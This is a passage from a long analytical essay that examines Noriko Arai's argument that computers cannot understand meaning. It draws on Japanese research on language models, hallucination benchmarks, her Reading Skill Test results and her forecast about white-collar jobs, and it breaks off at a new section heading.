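Torobo-kun's results were only part of Arai's case against the singularity. She is a logician, and she also argued from what mathematics can and can't express. The argument is in the second chapter of *AI vs. Children Who Can't Read Textbooks*, which has the title "Singularity is Science Fiction" in the publisher's English table of contents. It runs roughly as follows:

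1. Computers only calculate, so they can do only what people can put into mathematical form.
2. The mathematics available for this consists of logic, probability and statistics.
3. None of these can express meaning.
4. Computers therefore do not understand meaning.
5. Human-level intelligence requires an understanding of meaning.
6. Present technology will therefore not reach human-level intelligence, and the singularity will not come.

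Arai thinks of a computer as a piece of mathematics. In a lecture that Fujitsu published, she traced computers back to Russell's paradox, a contradiction that Bertrand Russell found in the foundations of mathematics in 1901. Until then, she said, mathematicians had written partly in ordinary language. The paradox led them to the idea of writing mathematics in a form that a machine could follow, and Turing's imaginary machine later became the basis for real computers. On this view, a computer can't handle anything that mathematics can't express.

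### A good Italian restaurant nearby

Arai (2018) illustrated the point with a restaurant search in *ＡＩ時代を生きるための『読解力』とは* ("What Is 'Reading Ability' for Living in the Age of AI?"), slides on the website of Tokyo's board of education. Someone asks a phone for a good Italian restaurant nearby. The software uses the GPS signal to locate the phone in Shinjuku, then searches for the keywords "Shinjuku", "good" and "Italian food". A ranking model orders the results. Arai concluded that AI can't understand meaning or guarantee a correct answer, although with big data and deep learning it is often right.

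In the book she also asks Siri, Apple's voice assistant, for a bad Italian restaurant, and it recommends much the same places as when she asks for a good one, whereas a person would notice that the question had changed.

Arai and the statistician Koken Ozaki (2017), in *デジタライゼーション時代に求められる人材育成* ("Training People for the Age of Digitalisation"), use a call centre to explain the problem. When a customer asks a question, the software has to find the entry in a list of frequently asked questions that is closest in meaning. This requires a mathematical definition of distance. But mathematics has no established method for dealing with meaning in the real world, so engineers measure how similar the two strings of words are on the surface. The software turns each string into a vector, a list of numbers, and learns from past calls which vectors belong together.

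This can work very well if the top-ranked entry is right 99% of the time. If it is right only 85% of the time, customers may be unhappy, so the company has a human operator choose from the top five entries. Arai and Ozaki say the call centre can become about 30% more efficient if those five include the right one 99% of the time. They don't think the software understands the customer in either case.

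### Present methods or all computers

Arai only sometimes limits the argument to current technology. With Ozaki, she wrote that "current theory", with the data and technology of the near future, could not produce an AI that communicates with people, judges a situation accurately and solves problems with them. They added that if an AI that understands meaning ever appears, it will be because of a new theory in mathematics. In a statement for the education company Benesse, Arai again referred to present and near-future AI. But she put no such limit on her restaurant slides, and one section of the book is headed "The Singularity Will Never Come".

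A gap in today's mathematics isn't enough to justify "never." Arai would also have to show that nobody can fill the gap, and she and Ozaki left open the possibility that somebody might. So the argument supports, at most, a forecast about the methods in use around 2017.

Language models are a fair test of that forecast. Google researchers published the transformer in June 2017, a month before Arai and Ozaki's paper came out. Language models work by assigning probabilities to possible next words, so if they understand meaning, they do it with the kind of mathematics that Arai said was not enough.

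### Whether calculating rules out understanding

Computers only calculate, but no single nerve cell understands Japanese either. If scientists can describe the brain's activity mathematically, as Matsuo expects, then premise 1 doesn't distinguish a brain from a computer. Arai can correctly reply that nobody has such a description yet, but that gap in neuroscience doesn't show that calculation and understanding are incompatible.

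Searle's "Chinese room", from 1980, is the best-known argument for Arai's position. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and answering written Chinese questions by following a rulebook, so well that people outside take him for a Chinese speaker. The man understands none of the Chinese, and Searle concluded that a computer doesn't understand anything just by following a program. The usual reply is that the man corresponds to only one part of the computer, and the question is whether the whole system understands.

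Searle also pointed out that a simulated storm does not make anyone wet. A simulated calculator, however, really does add. Translation seems to be more like addition, because a good translation is equally useful whether a person or a computer produced it. The experience of understanding a sentence might be more like the storm. Whether calculation could be enough for understanding therefore depends on what "understanding" means.

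The second premise is false if taken literally, since mathematics also includes geometry, algebra and calculus. Language models rely heavily on algebra and calculus. Arai presumably means that logic, probability and statistics are the only parts of mathematics people can use to describe reasoning and language. Even on that reading, logic can express some meanings, as it did when Torobo-kun's mathematics program turned sentences into formulas.

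In slides for Japan's Association for Natural Language Processing, Arai asked whether language processing could ever be more than an approximation. One of her examples comes from Natsume Sōseki's novel *I Am a Cat*, in which a cat called Mikeko boasts about her owner's connection to Tenshōin, the widow of a shogun. The owner is the daughter of a nephew of the mother-in-law of the younger sister of Tenshōin's secretary. A program that counts how often names occur together can detect only that the two women are connected, while one that uses logic can follow the chain and identify the exact relationship.

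Mathematics can express this. Torobo-kun's builders found that the logical approach required people to enter too much by hand. Language models avoided that work by learning from text.

Large language models also arrived without the theory that Arai and Ozaki thought would have to come first. Tsujii (2023) reports in *ChatGPT革命* ("The ChatGPT Revolution") that researchers had found that models with more than 100 billion parameters could apply the method from one worked arithmetic problem to similar ones. Smaller models couldn't, and nobody had explained why size made the difference. Technology has often preceded theory. Steam engines, for example, pumped water out of mines for more than a century before physicists worked out the laws of thermodynamics.

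### What patterns of words contain

The dispute over premise 3 is partly about how much meaning a computer can recover from the way people use words. Sadao Kurohashi explained the basic method in a lecture to university teachers the month before he became head of Arai's institute. In *ChatGPTの仕組みと社会へのインパクト* ("How ChatGPT Works and Its Impact on Society"), Kurohashi (2023) says that a language model represents each word as a vector of 1,000 to 10,000 numbers, and that words with similar meanings have similar vectors. "Apple" is close to "mandarin" and far from "car". This leaves plenty of room for fine distinctions, because even if each of 1,000 numbers could only be 1 or −1, there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰⁰, possible vectors.

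A small invented example shows how counting can produce such vectors. Suppose that in some collection of text the three words occur near "ate", "peeled" and "parked" this many times:

| | ate | peeled | parked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| apple | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| mandarin | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| car | 0 | 0 | 12 |

A standard measure of similarity, the cosine, is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors with nothing in common. For "apple" and "mandarin" it is (10 × 8 + 6 × 9) / (√136 × √145), or about 0.95. For "apple" and "car" it is 0. The computer has grouped apples with mandarins without being told that both are fruit.

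Arai and Ozaki knew about word vectors but still called the similarity between them surface similarity. People write "good" and "bad" in much the same places, such as before "restaurant" and after "the pasta was", so simply counting nearby words gives the two similar vectors despite their opposite meanings. A search engine that relied on such vectors could easily offer the same restaurants whether a user asked for good ones or bad ones.

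The transformer largely solved this problem. Its attention mechanism weights earlier words, even distant ones, by how much they matter for predicting the next word, so "bad" can change the whole answer. A current language model may well respond to a request for a bad Italian restaurant with a question about why the user wants one.

Tsujii, who called talk of the singularity hype, still doubted in 2023 that this amounted to understanding. In his example, a model learns that "people eat apples" is more probable than "apples eat people", and so picks up both a rule of English grammar and a fact about the world. But it learns what sounds natural, which is not always true. "X is the president of Y" sounds natural for any person and company but is usually false. According to Tsujii, people understand the world and put that understanding into words, while the model works only with this "shadow world"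 of language.

Two years later, Tsujii had changed his mind about understanding. *言語処理から見たマルチモーダルAI* ("Multimodal AI from the Viewpoint of Language Processing") (Tsujii, 2025) reports informal translation experiments. The Japanese word *ue* can mean "on" or "above". When he asked a model to translate a request to turn off the lamp *ue* the table, it wrote "on the table". When he told it beforehand that the lamp hung from the ceiling, it wrote "above" instead and explained the difference.

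Tsujii also gave the model an English story in which men break into a house where women live. One version ends when "they" take the money and leave, and the other when "they" call the police. Japanese uses different words for a group of men and a group of women, so the translator has to know who "they" are. The grammar doesn't show this, so the translator has to rely on knowing that burglars rarely call the police. The model chose correctly both times. When Tsujii asked it to make the English clearer, it replaced "they" with "the women" and "the intruders", although his story didn't contain the word "intruder".

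Tsujii concluded that the model had built up much of the system of concepts that human language expresses. He writes that applying general knowledge to a particular situation is central to human intelligence and had been extremely hard to achieve. He tested only a handful of sentences and didn't compare the model with human translators. But the abilities he describes are the ones that Arai and Ozaki said AI lacked. They gave the example of a sentence about Europe having longer summer days than Japan because it is further north. A person can work out that Europe's summer nights are shorter, they wrote, but AI lacks the common sense to know that a day consists of daytime and night. They thought AI would need a dramatic breakthrough to solve such problems. By 2025, language models routinely made this kind of inference.

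Kurohashi's view changed in a similar way. In 2023 he said nobody knew how well ChatGPT could generalise or draw analogies. In a spring 2025 interview he said AI had only very recently begun to have "real cleverness", the kind that supports people's intellectual work, and he distinguished this from a supercomputer's speed.

### Three senses of understanding

Arai's argument seems stronger than it is because "understanding meaning" can refer to at least three things. It can mean using words reliably, so that a machine answers new questions correctly and adjusts when someone changes a detail. It can mean connecting words to the things, perceptions and actions they are about, which is called symbol grounding. Or it can mean consciously grasping what a sentence means, as a person does when they suddenly get a joke.

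| Sense of "understand" | What would be evidence for it | What an exam can show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliable performance | Correct answers to new and altered questions | A good deal |
| Symbol grounding | Using words to recognise and handle real things | Very little |
| Conscious grasp | No agreed test | Almost nothing |

Torobo-kun's failures were good evidence that its programs did not perform reliably, but they were no evidence about consciousness, since many conscious people fail the University of Tokyo exam. Similarly, the high scores of 2026 show that the models answer this kind of question reliably, but do not show that they are conscious.

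The 2045 thesis requires only reliable performance, so Arai's premise 5 must also be about performance. But her general argument that calculation can't contain meaning is most plausible if "meaning" refers to conscious understanding. If the word refers to performance throughout her argument, language models have refuted premise 3 for many tasks. If it refers to conscious understanding, premise 5 has no support.

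Arai's description of what people have and machines lack is closer to grounding or consciousness. She told Benesse that the biggest difference between AI and people is whether they can feel the reality of a thing, and that people who can feel it can beat AI. The philosopher Tetsuya Furuta makes a related point in a discussion published by NINJAL (2025), Japan's national institute for the Japanese language, where he quotes Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that words have a soul and not only a meaning. A poet who rejects a word because it feels wrong may be responding to something like this, and it is hard to say what a machine would have to do to show that it felt the same.

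### Words and the body

Philosophers call the problem of connecting words to the world the "symbol grounding problem", a name that comes from Stevan Harnad. In 1990, he compared a computer to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Each definition uses only more Chinese words, so the learner never finds out what any of them refer to.

Mutsumi Imai, a psychologist who studies how children learn language, thinks people understand words through bodily experience, not just through definitions made of other words. In the closing chapter of *学力喪失* ("The Loss of Academic Ability"), Imai (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers tie a ribbon from a baby's leg to a mobile. The baby soon learns to move the mobile by kicking. It then tries kicks that don't work, apparently because it wants to know how the mobile works as well as how to move it. Imai sees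 language, and eventually mathematics and science, as extensions of this exploration.

Adults can't simply tell a small child what a word means. When they point at a rabbit and say "rabbit", the child has to guess whether the word refers to the animal, its fur or the way it runs. In *生成AI時代に求められることばの力と思考力* ("The Powers of Language and Thought Needed in the Age of Generative AI"), Imai (2026) mentions a two-year-old who said *hairu*, "go in", both when getting into the bath and when getting out. The child seems to have thought the word meant stepping over the edge. Children make such guesses by abduction, the kind of inference that Nishigaki also emphasizes, and correct them as they use the words. Imai says that this process makes knowledge of words part of the body, and people can then use it freely in new situations. Generative AI, by contrast, extracts the relations between words from a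 mass of data and predicts the next word.

This is a convincing account of the difference between how children and language models learn. Children also need far less language than models do. Kurohashi gives the example of a model trained on 300 billion words. But two learners can acquire the same ability in different ways. People blind from birth can learn from sighted people that orange is more like red than like blue.

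Imai also used the difference to explain what AI couldn't do. She wrote in 2024 that ChatGPT-4 couldn't solve the University of Tokyo's mathematics questions because it lacked the intuition to see a problem as a whole, and that AI couldn't tell which of its knowledge would help with a new problem. She allowed that AI might later do things it couldn't do then. Within two years, models had scored full marks on the university's mathematics exams, so either AI can have such intuition without a body or the questions can be solved without it. In the 2026 article, she says that AI is more fluent than humans and concentrates on how people learn.

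Models are weaker where words have to lead to action. Tsujii gives the example of a robot told to move an apple from a table to a shelf. The robot has to connect "apple" with a typical shape, colour and weight, then find the particular apple in front of it and choose a suitable grip. Many groups were working on this problem in 2025. The limitation is serious for a household robot but much smaller for a program that does mathematics or writes software, because the objects in those tasks are also symbols.

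Tadahiro Taniguchi, a roboticist then at Ritsumeikan University, goes further than Imai. Taniguchi (2023) argues in *大規模言語モデルが学ぶ「言語」を生む人間の意味生成の理解に向けて* ("Towards Understanding How Humans Create the Meaning Behind the Language That Large Language Models Learn") that a text has no meaning in itself and an interpreter has to give it one. When a baby cries, for example, the mother decides that it is hungry. Following Peirce, he says a sign acquires meaning only when somebody connects it with an object. A stuffed toy on a bed can mean a dead daughter's absence, but only to someone who knew her.

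Taniguchi accepts that AI has almost caught up with people in what it can do with language. He thinks AI researchers naturally look for a task that requires understanding and treat success at it as understanding. In his view, this leaves out the beings who create meaning. Language models depend on text that people wrote while trying to cope with the world and with each other. He compares the models to children who consume what working adults produce, and adds that they have a slight air of pretending to know things.

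This account describes what language models lack better than Arai's does, and it also explains why they work. If millions of people have already connected words to rabbits, baths and restaurants, much of what they learned will be in the patterns of their writing, and a model can use it without direct contact with those things.

Taniguchi also has a mathematical theory of how meaning arises, although Arai and Ozaki thought mathematics had no established way to deal with meaning. In his "naming game", two robots look at the same objects and each sorts them into its own categories. One robot proposes a name for an object, and the other compares how well that name and its own current name fit what it has seen. If the proposed name fits better, the second robot accepts it. If it fits only half as well, the robot accepts it with a probability of one half. The robots then keep swapping roles. Taniguchi's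 group showed that, under certain conditions, they end up with shared names that combine what both have observed. He suggests that human language may work in the same way, with a whole society pooling its experience in words.

He calls this a hypothesis, and robots naming objects is far simpler than the language of Sōseki's novels. But the game uses only probability and statistics, so it is at least a counterexample to the idea that they have nothing to do with meaning. It also suggests how AI might come to take part in making language, which Taniguchi regards as the next step.

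### What Arai has said since ChatGPT

In September 2024 Arai spoke to Japan's education ministry about generative AI. In her slides, *生成AIの教育に及ぼす影響について* ("On the Effects of Generative AI on Education"), Arai (2024) accepted that ChatGPT responded to instructions flexibly and accurately. She also thought generative AI probably had a chance of passing the exams of highly selective universities.

This was a large concession. In the Benesse statement, she had said that a robot couldn't pass the hardest national universities' exams because AI couldn't understand meaning and so had no chance with problems it had never seen. If that was the right explanation, a machine that passes does understand meaning, at least in the sense the exam requires. She could say instead that the exam never required an understanding of meaning. She and Ozaki had already moved towards this view in 2017, when they noted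 that Torobo-kun could assemble plausible history essays by searching and pasting. They concluded that what matters is whether an exam contains questions that nobody can solve without understanding them. But if the exam never required understanding, it was always a poor test of it, and Torobo-kun's failure to pass is weak evidence that computers don't understand meaning.

Arai's 2024 slides focus mainly on correctness and do not repeat the claim that AI can't understand meaning. She says that ChatGPT is designed to produce plausible text, and that facts are a by-product. In her view, it therefore "hallucinates", or produces false statements, and she sees no prospect of a fundamental solution, even if developers improve its logical reasoning. Her example is an answer to a question from the University of Tokyo's 2022 exam, which the marker gave zero because every century in it was wrong. The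 answer said that the conqueror Babur took Turkestan in the thirteenth century, but he conquered northern India in the sixteenth.

Arai argued that people will hardly ever notice such mistakes unless they read well, know how to check facts and are experts in the subject. She therefore advised teachers to use generative AI only where they can check the output themselves, and said that children should first learn to read. She calls the skill they need *shin dokkairyoku* (シン読解力), roughly "new reading ability", and used the term as the title of her 2025 book.

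After ChatGPT, Arai changed the emphasis of her argument more than its content. The 2018 restaurant slides already included the claims that AI cannot understand meaning and that it cannot guarantee correctness, but she now put the second claim first. That claim is easier to defend, but it is a much weaker objection to the singularity, because engineers build better computers without being able to guarantee correct answers either.

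Arai had long worried about people settling for approximations. In an essay for the company journal *Hitachi Hyoron* (2016), she explained that she had no microwave because microwaves ruin rice cakes, which taste better grilled. She wrote that people notice the difference at first, but choose the microwave because it is less trouble and believe they can go back to the grill whenever it matters. Citing the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, she thought they were wrong, because people's tools change them. The same worry applies to students who let ChatGPT write their essays, even if the essays are good.

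### How often models guess

The claim about correctness is easier to test than the claim about meaning. In November 2025 the testing firm Artificial Analysis introduced a benchmark of 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) defines a model's "hallucination rate" as the share of the questions it failed to answer correctly where it gave a wrong answer, rather than a partial answer or an admission that it didn't know. The rate therefore measures how often a model guesses when it should have admitted that it didn't know, not the share of all its answers that are wrong.

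Results in autumn 2026 varied widely. Artificial Analysis's "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index..." (November 2026) gives a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, while its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) gives 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

These figures are easy to misread because a model with a lower rate can give more wrong answers. If one model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 59 of the other 100, its rate is 59%. If another answers 400 correctly and guesses wrongly on 120 of the other 600, its rate is 20%, though it gives about twice as many wrong answers. A program that always said "I don't know" would have a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B, which is far smaller than the leading models, has the third-lowest rate on the list, at 8%.

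Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the best net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, but its hallucination rate is nearly as high as GPT-6.2 Astra's. It answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67, so it must have got about 12% wrong and left about 9% unanswered or only partly answered. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 12 / 21, or 57%.

Companies' own figures may measure something different, and neither of the hallucination rates OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model than the one with the 59% rate, is comparable with 59%. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave a rate of 4.2% at launch and changed it to 2% within hours. OpenAI said it had corrected the numbers to reflect its best estimate of the model's performance.

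Arai is right that no model can guarantee correctness. Even a model with a 4% rate sometimes guesses, and a teacher who reads a confident answer can't tell whether it is a guess. But the figures are evidence against her explanation. If models made things up simply because they calculate what is plausible, they should all do so at similar rates, but one guesses at about fifteen times the rate of another. The rate can also vary with a model's settings. Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort.

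Artificial Analysis has a better explanation, which is that most tests reward guessing. If a right answer earns a point and a wrong one loses nothing, guessing is always the better strategy. If a wrong answer loses a point, guessing helps only when the chance of being right is above 50%. Developers who train a model to do well on the first kind of test will get a model that guesses. In March 2023 Kurohashi observed that a language model sometimes just keeps generating text when it should output "I don't know". By autumn 2026, Gemini 4 Argon declined or gave only a partial answer in 96% of the cases where it couldn't answer correctly.

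Models had also learned a great deal. In November 2025, even the best models had net scores only slightly above zero, and all but three were more likely to answer wrongly than correctly. A year later the best score was 67, although Artificial Analysis had since removed questions that had become too easy.

Logic can guarantee that a mathematical proof is correct. When the proof checker Lean accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, however many wrong guesses came before it, and Lean checks the proof purely by calculating. No similar program exists for checking what century Babur lived in. To check that, a reader needs a reliable source and has to understand it.

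## The Reading Skill Test and the forecast about jobs

Torobo-kun beat about three-quarters of the candidates on a national mock exam in 2016, although Arai thought it understood none of the questions. According to *The Limits of AI*, an article on the website Nippon.com, the program also used textbooks and Wikipedia to assemble essays that were better than most students', and these results led Arai to ask how well the students could read.

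Arai already had some reason to worry from a 2011 survey of more than 5,000 university students, which she had worked on with the Mathematical Society of Japan. Arai and Ozaki report that nearly all the students could calculate an average, but a quarter did not understand what an average means. Fewer than 20% could explain why an even number plus an odd number is always odd, and including answers that came close raises the figure to only 34%. The explanation takes one line: 2*n* + (2*m* + 1) = 2(*n* + *m*) + 1. Arai and Ozaki suspected that schools were producing people who could follow procedures without understanding them.

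Torobo-kun's scores are weak evidence for this suspicion, because the program could search whole textbooks during the exam, while a student who understands the Gupta dynasty may still forget the name of its capital. To find out whether pupils could read, Arai had to test their reading directly.

### What the test measures

Arai's group developed the Reading Skill Test, which uses passages of about 50 to 200 characters, mostly from school textbooks and dictionaries. Each passage contains the information that the reader needs, and the test leaves out literature and opinion writing. It originally had six types of question. An invented passage can illustrate all of them:

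A tidal island is one that people can reach on foot at low tide but not at high tide. Gull Island is a tidal island, but its neighbour, Seal Island, is not.

| Type | What the reader has to do | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence structure | Work out which words belong together | Seal Island has the lighthouse |
| Reference | Find what a pronoun or an omitted word stands for | "Its" means Gull Island's |
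| Paraphrase | Decide whether two sentences mean the same | "People can walk to Gull Island only at high tide" means something different |
| Inference | Decide whether a statement follows from the passage, conflicts with it or does neither | "People can walk to Seal Island at low tide" does neither |
| Figure | Choose the pictures that fit the text | Gull Island at high tide has water all round it |
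| Example | Choose the cases that fit a definition | An island whose only path disappears under the sea twice a day |

The inference question is the hardest. The right answer is that the statement about Seal Island neither follows from the passage nor conflicts with it. People can walk to a tidal island at low tide but not at high tide. Seal Island is not a tidal island, so it fails at least one of these conditions. Perhaps nobody can ever walk there, or it has a bridge and people can walk there at any time. The passage leaves both possibilities open, but a hurried reader may see a conflict just because Seal Island is not a tidal island.

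In one paraphrase question from the test, pupils read that in 1639 the shogunate expelled the Portuguese and ordered the *daimyō* (regional lords) to guard the coasts. They then had to say whether this meant the same as a sentence in which the lords ordered the shogunate to guard the coasts. Only 57% of junior high school pupils correctly answered that it didn't, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

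In another passage, pupils read that "Alex" is a name for both men and women, and is short for the woman's name Alexandra and the man's name Alexander. They had to complete the sentence "Alexandra's nickname is ...". According to Arai's 2018 slides, 38% of junior high school pupils chose "Alex" and 39% chose "female".

In one question, pupils had to choose which of four drawings showed a circle that passes through the origin and the point (1, 1) and touches the *x*-axis. The correct circle touches the axis at the origin and has its centre at (0, 1). Pupils could find it by checking each drawing against the description, without any algebra. Only 25% of third-year junior high school pupils and 45% of third-year high school pupils chose correctly, though the high school result comes from just 42 people.

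A computer picks each pupil's questions at random, so the researchers can't simply compare marks. They use item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each question's difficulty and each pupil's ability together. In its simplest form, the probability of a right answer is 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *b*)), where *θ* is the pupil's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty. A pupil whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one whose ability is a unit higher has a 73% chance. The researchers also discard questions that better readers are no more likely to get right than weaker readers.

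### The results

Arai and Ozaki had results from 15,290 people, ranging from pupils in the last year of primary school to working adults. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for pupils in three school years. The figures in brackets are the percentages of pupils whose scores were not statistically better than guessing.

| Type | First year, junior high | Third year, junior high | Third year, high school |
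| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence structure | 56.4 (44.6) | 64.5 (29.3) | 87.5 (3.0) |
| Reference | 55.4 (46.5) | 66.8 (24.4) | 86.9 (2.2) |
| Paraphrase | 67.3 (58.1) | 74.7 (41.8) | 90.5 (8.5) |
| Inference | 50.6 (68.4) | 57.9 (49.9) | 74.9 (19.1) |
| Figure | 26.4 (57.7) | 36.3 (34.5) | 53.2 (4.4) |
| Example | 23.6 (62.1) | 33.7 (41.4) | 51.3 (14.3) |

The high school pupils came from schools that send almost everyone on to further study, so they don't represent high school pupils nationwide. Arai and Ozaki themselves attribute the jump between junior high and high school to entrance exams, which keep weaker readers out of these schools.

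In *Reading Skill Test to Diagnose Basic Language Skills in Comparison to Machines*, Arai, Todo and colleagues (2017) reported separately on 1,758 pupils at six public junior high schools in the city with the best results in its prefecture on the 2016 national achievement tests. Even there, 66% of first-year pupils did no better than chance on inference, as did 42% of third-year pupils. Arai's *2017 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report* covers a later, larger sample of 45,000 people and seven types of question, because the group had split the example questions into dictionary definitions and definitions from mathematics and science.

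The figures in brackets are the most alarming and the easiest to misunderstand, because a pupil can score "not statistically better than guessing" without having guessed. Suppose a pupil answers ten paraphrase questions, each with two options. At the usual 5% level, the pupil needs nine right answers to count as better than chance, because a guesser gets eight or more about 5.5% of the time. A pupil who can answer 75% of such questions will get nine or ten right only about 24% of the time, so the method would usually count this pupil as a possible guesser.

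Pupils in the 2017 study had four minutes for each type of question, which also put slow readers at a disadvantage. A pupil who answered only three paraphrase questions couldn't count as better than chance even if all three answers were right, since a guesser has a one in eight chance of doing the same.

The published figures vary widely. In the six-school study, 10.7% of first-year pupils were near chance on paraphrase, compared with 58.1% in Arai and Ozaki's paper, although the average score was only about five points higher. That small difference in reading ability can hardly explain the gap, so the share probably depends heavily on how many questions pupils answered or how the researchers calculated it. For third-year pupils in 2018, the test provider's brochure gives 15.6% for sentence structure, much lower than in the table, and 65.1% for inference, much higher. The average scores are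 more reliable, and they are low enough to justify concern.

### What the scores say about reading

Pupils might have done badly because they didn't care about a test that had no effect on their grades. Arai and Ozaki respond to this objection by citing a test question about where different religions have spread. One of its four options was Hinduism, which the passage didn't mention. If many high school pupils had answered at random, many would have picked it, but only 1% did. This is good evidence that those high school pupils were trying, but it doesn't show that the younger ones tried equally hard.

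The scores are related to school results. In Arai's 2024 slides, their correlations with Saitama Prefecture's tests of Japanese, mathematics and English range from 0.38 to 0.71, so the reading scores account for between about 15% and 50% of the variation in those tests. Her 2018 slides give higher correlations, 0.81 to 0.88, between the average reading scores of 48 institutions and how selective they were. But averaging removes most of the differences between individuals, so the higher correlations are much less informative about any one pupil.

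Arai suggested that reading ability probably determines which high school a pupil can enter. The correlations can't show this, because intelligence or family wealth could improve both reading and exam results. In her data, schools with more pupils on financial assistance had lower scores. Her group also asked pupils about their reading, study and daily habits, and found no meaningful correlation between any answer and reading ability. That is surprising if the test measures something children learn by reading.

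Yoichi Koga, who studies the teaching of Japanese, compared ten tests that schools might use to find out why teenagers struggle with explanatory texts. *説明的文章の読解力アセスメントの構成概念と情報提供内容の検討* ("The Constructs and Feedback of Reading Assessments for Explanatory Texts"; Koga, 2023) notes that the Reading Skill Test covers single sentences and references between sentences, but not the structure of a whole text or argument. The test gives a score for each skill without explaining how the skills combine or why a pupil has trouble. Koga also cites a statistical study in which the test seemed to measure part of people's ability to process mathematics, as would be expected of a question about a circle and the *x*-axis. But there is growing evidence, Koga notes, that the skills it measures affect how well people understand longer texts. Earlier tests also measured sentence analysis, generally as grammar,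 but apparently without showing this link.

A wrong answer can also come from haste. Yuri Kagimoto gave some of Arai's best-known questions to students at a technical college in Nara. In *「論理力を試そう！」テストの実施・分析* ("Results of the 'Let's Test Your Logical Force!' Test"), Kagimoto concludes that students may have misread the passages by skipping words. Students who skip words need to slow down, which is different from the help needed by those who read every word and still misunderstand.

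The test's low scores in 2017 don't show that reading has got worse, because there are no earlier results to compare them with. Arai and Ozaki had pointed out that nobody had ever surveyed whether pupils could read their textbooks. But in her statement for Benesse, Arai said the results suggested that a growing number of children couldn't read texts, and she blamed homes with no newspaper and less family television.

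Results from other tests are also inconclusive. The Japan Times reports that third-year junior high school pupils' average score in Japanese on the national achievement test fell from 58.4% to 54.6% in fiscal 2025, the lowest since the format changed in fiscal 2019. But the questions change every year, and pupils struggled particularly with writing. On PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, Japan's reading score fell from 516 in 2015 to 504 in 2018, then returned to 516 in 2022.

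### How software does on the same questions

Arai wanted to compare people with machines as well as with each other. She and Ozaki thought AI could already do fairly well on sentence structure, reference and paraphrase, but expected it to have trouble with inference, figures and examples until there was a sudden and dramatic innovation. The six-school study instead grouped paraphrase with inference as very hard for software.

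The only published machine score on the test seems to be from that study, in which Arai and colleagues ran the sentence-structure questions through CaboCha, a program that analyses Japanese grammar. CaboCha got 66% right, compared with an average of 65% for second-year pupils and 70% for third-year pupils. Most of its errors came from sentences with several verbs, where the grammar allowed more than one reading and only the meaning showed which was right. Pupils also found these sentences difficult and got 55% of them right.

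Arai and Ozaki concluded that many pupils read superficially, as AI does, because they did worst on the three types of question that AI was expected to find hardest. But people who understood everything might show the same pattern if those questions were harder. The figure and example questions are also harder to guess, since pupils have to choose every correct option. With four boxes and at least one ticked, there are 15 possible answers, and only one is right. High school pupils also did much worse on figures and examples than on sentence structure, even though few of them scored near chance.

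Nobody appears to have published a language model's scores on the Reading Skill Test, although Nakajima's 2024 reading guide for Kindai University mentions that Arai planned to use it on AI as well. Researchers have given models other reading tests. Chisato Saida's 2024 study in the journal of the Kantō-Kōshin'etsu English education society found that GPT-4 averaged 91.3 out of 100 on the English reading sections of three national university entrance tests. Itabashi and Matsubayashi's 2024 paper *物語文に対する大規模言語モデルの読解能力の分析* ("An Analysis of Large Language Models' Ability to Read Stories") tested GPT-4 on 108 questions from high school entrance exams. The model scored far above chance but was weaker when the answer depended on a particular detail in the text. Neither result shows how GPT-4, or a model from 2026, would do on Arai's questions.

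Schools nevertheless continued to teach the old expectations about AI. In July 2022, a newsletter from Noda Junior High School in Fukushima listed sentence structure and reference as AI's strengths, paraphrase and inference as its weaknesses, and figures and examples as difficult for it.

### Half of white-collar work by 2030

The reading results led to Arai's alternative to the singularity, in which machines never surpass humanity but still cause a great deal of harm. Kuwahara (2018), in *A Warning About Japan's Future?*, reports that in a 2010 book Arai predicted AI would perform half of all white-collar jobs in 2030. With the arguments from her later work, the case runs as follows:

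1. AI can take over work that has fixed inputs, clear right answers and plenty of past examples.
2. By 2030 this will be about half of white-collar work.
3. The remaining work requires an understanding of meaning, so it is safe from AI.
4. People who want to move into the remaining jobs will have to keep learning from documents, often without a teacher.
5. People who read only on the surface can't do this.
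6. Unemployment and insecure work will therefore grow even while employers are short of workers.

The forecast is step 2, and step 3 is the reason to think the losses will stop there. In the English version of their paper, *Cultivating Human Resources for the Era of Digitalization* (2017), Arai and Ozaki contrast a call centre with a handyman. Both listen to customers and solve their problems, but the call centre can match each question to a list, while the handyman has to understand the situation. They also thought AI would be unable to do work that requires correct judgement from very few examples, or that creates new kinds of business. Few people can learn to do these things, they wrote, just as few can learn to run 100 metres in under ten seconds. But they thought anyone who could read, listen and communicate well would not need to fear AI.

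Step 3 has failed for much of the work that people do at a desk. AI now does work that requires interpreting vague requests, such as programming, and work that has no solved examples to copy, such as open mathematical problems. Employers pay for the program or the proof, even if AI produces it without conscious understanding, as Arai could argue. Handymen are safer because their work needs hands as well as judgement. In her slides, Arai rightly listed nursing care and clearing snow as hard to automate, and noted that advanced professional qualifications did not guarantee safety.

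The forecast can be right even if the reason given for it is wrong. If AI can also do work that requires understanding, good readers will lose their jobs too, and the estimate of half may be too low. It could also be too high, because companies may be slow to use AI even for work that it does well.

We also can't tell from the phrase "half of white-collar jobs" how many people will be out of work. Suppose 100 people in an office each work eight hours a day, and AI does half of their work. The remaining 400 hours would need only 50 people. But if the service becomes cheaper and customers want twice as much of it, the office still needs all 100.

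### The labour studies of 2026

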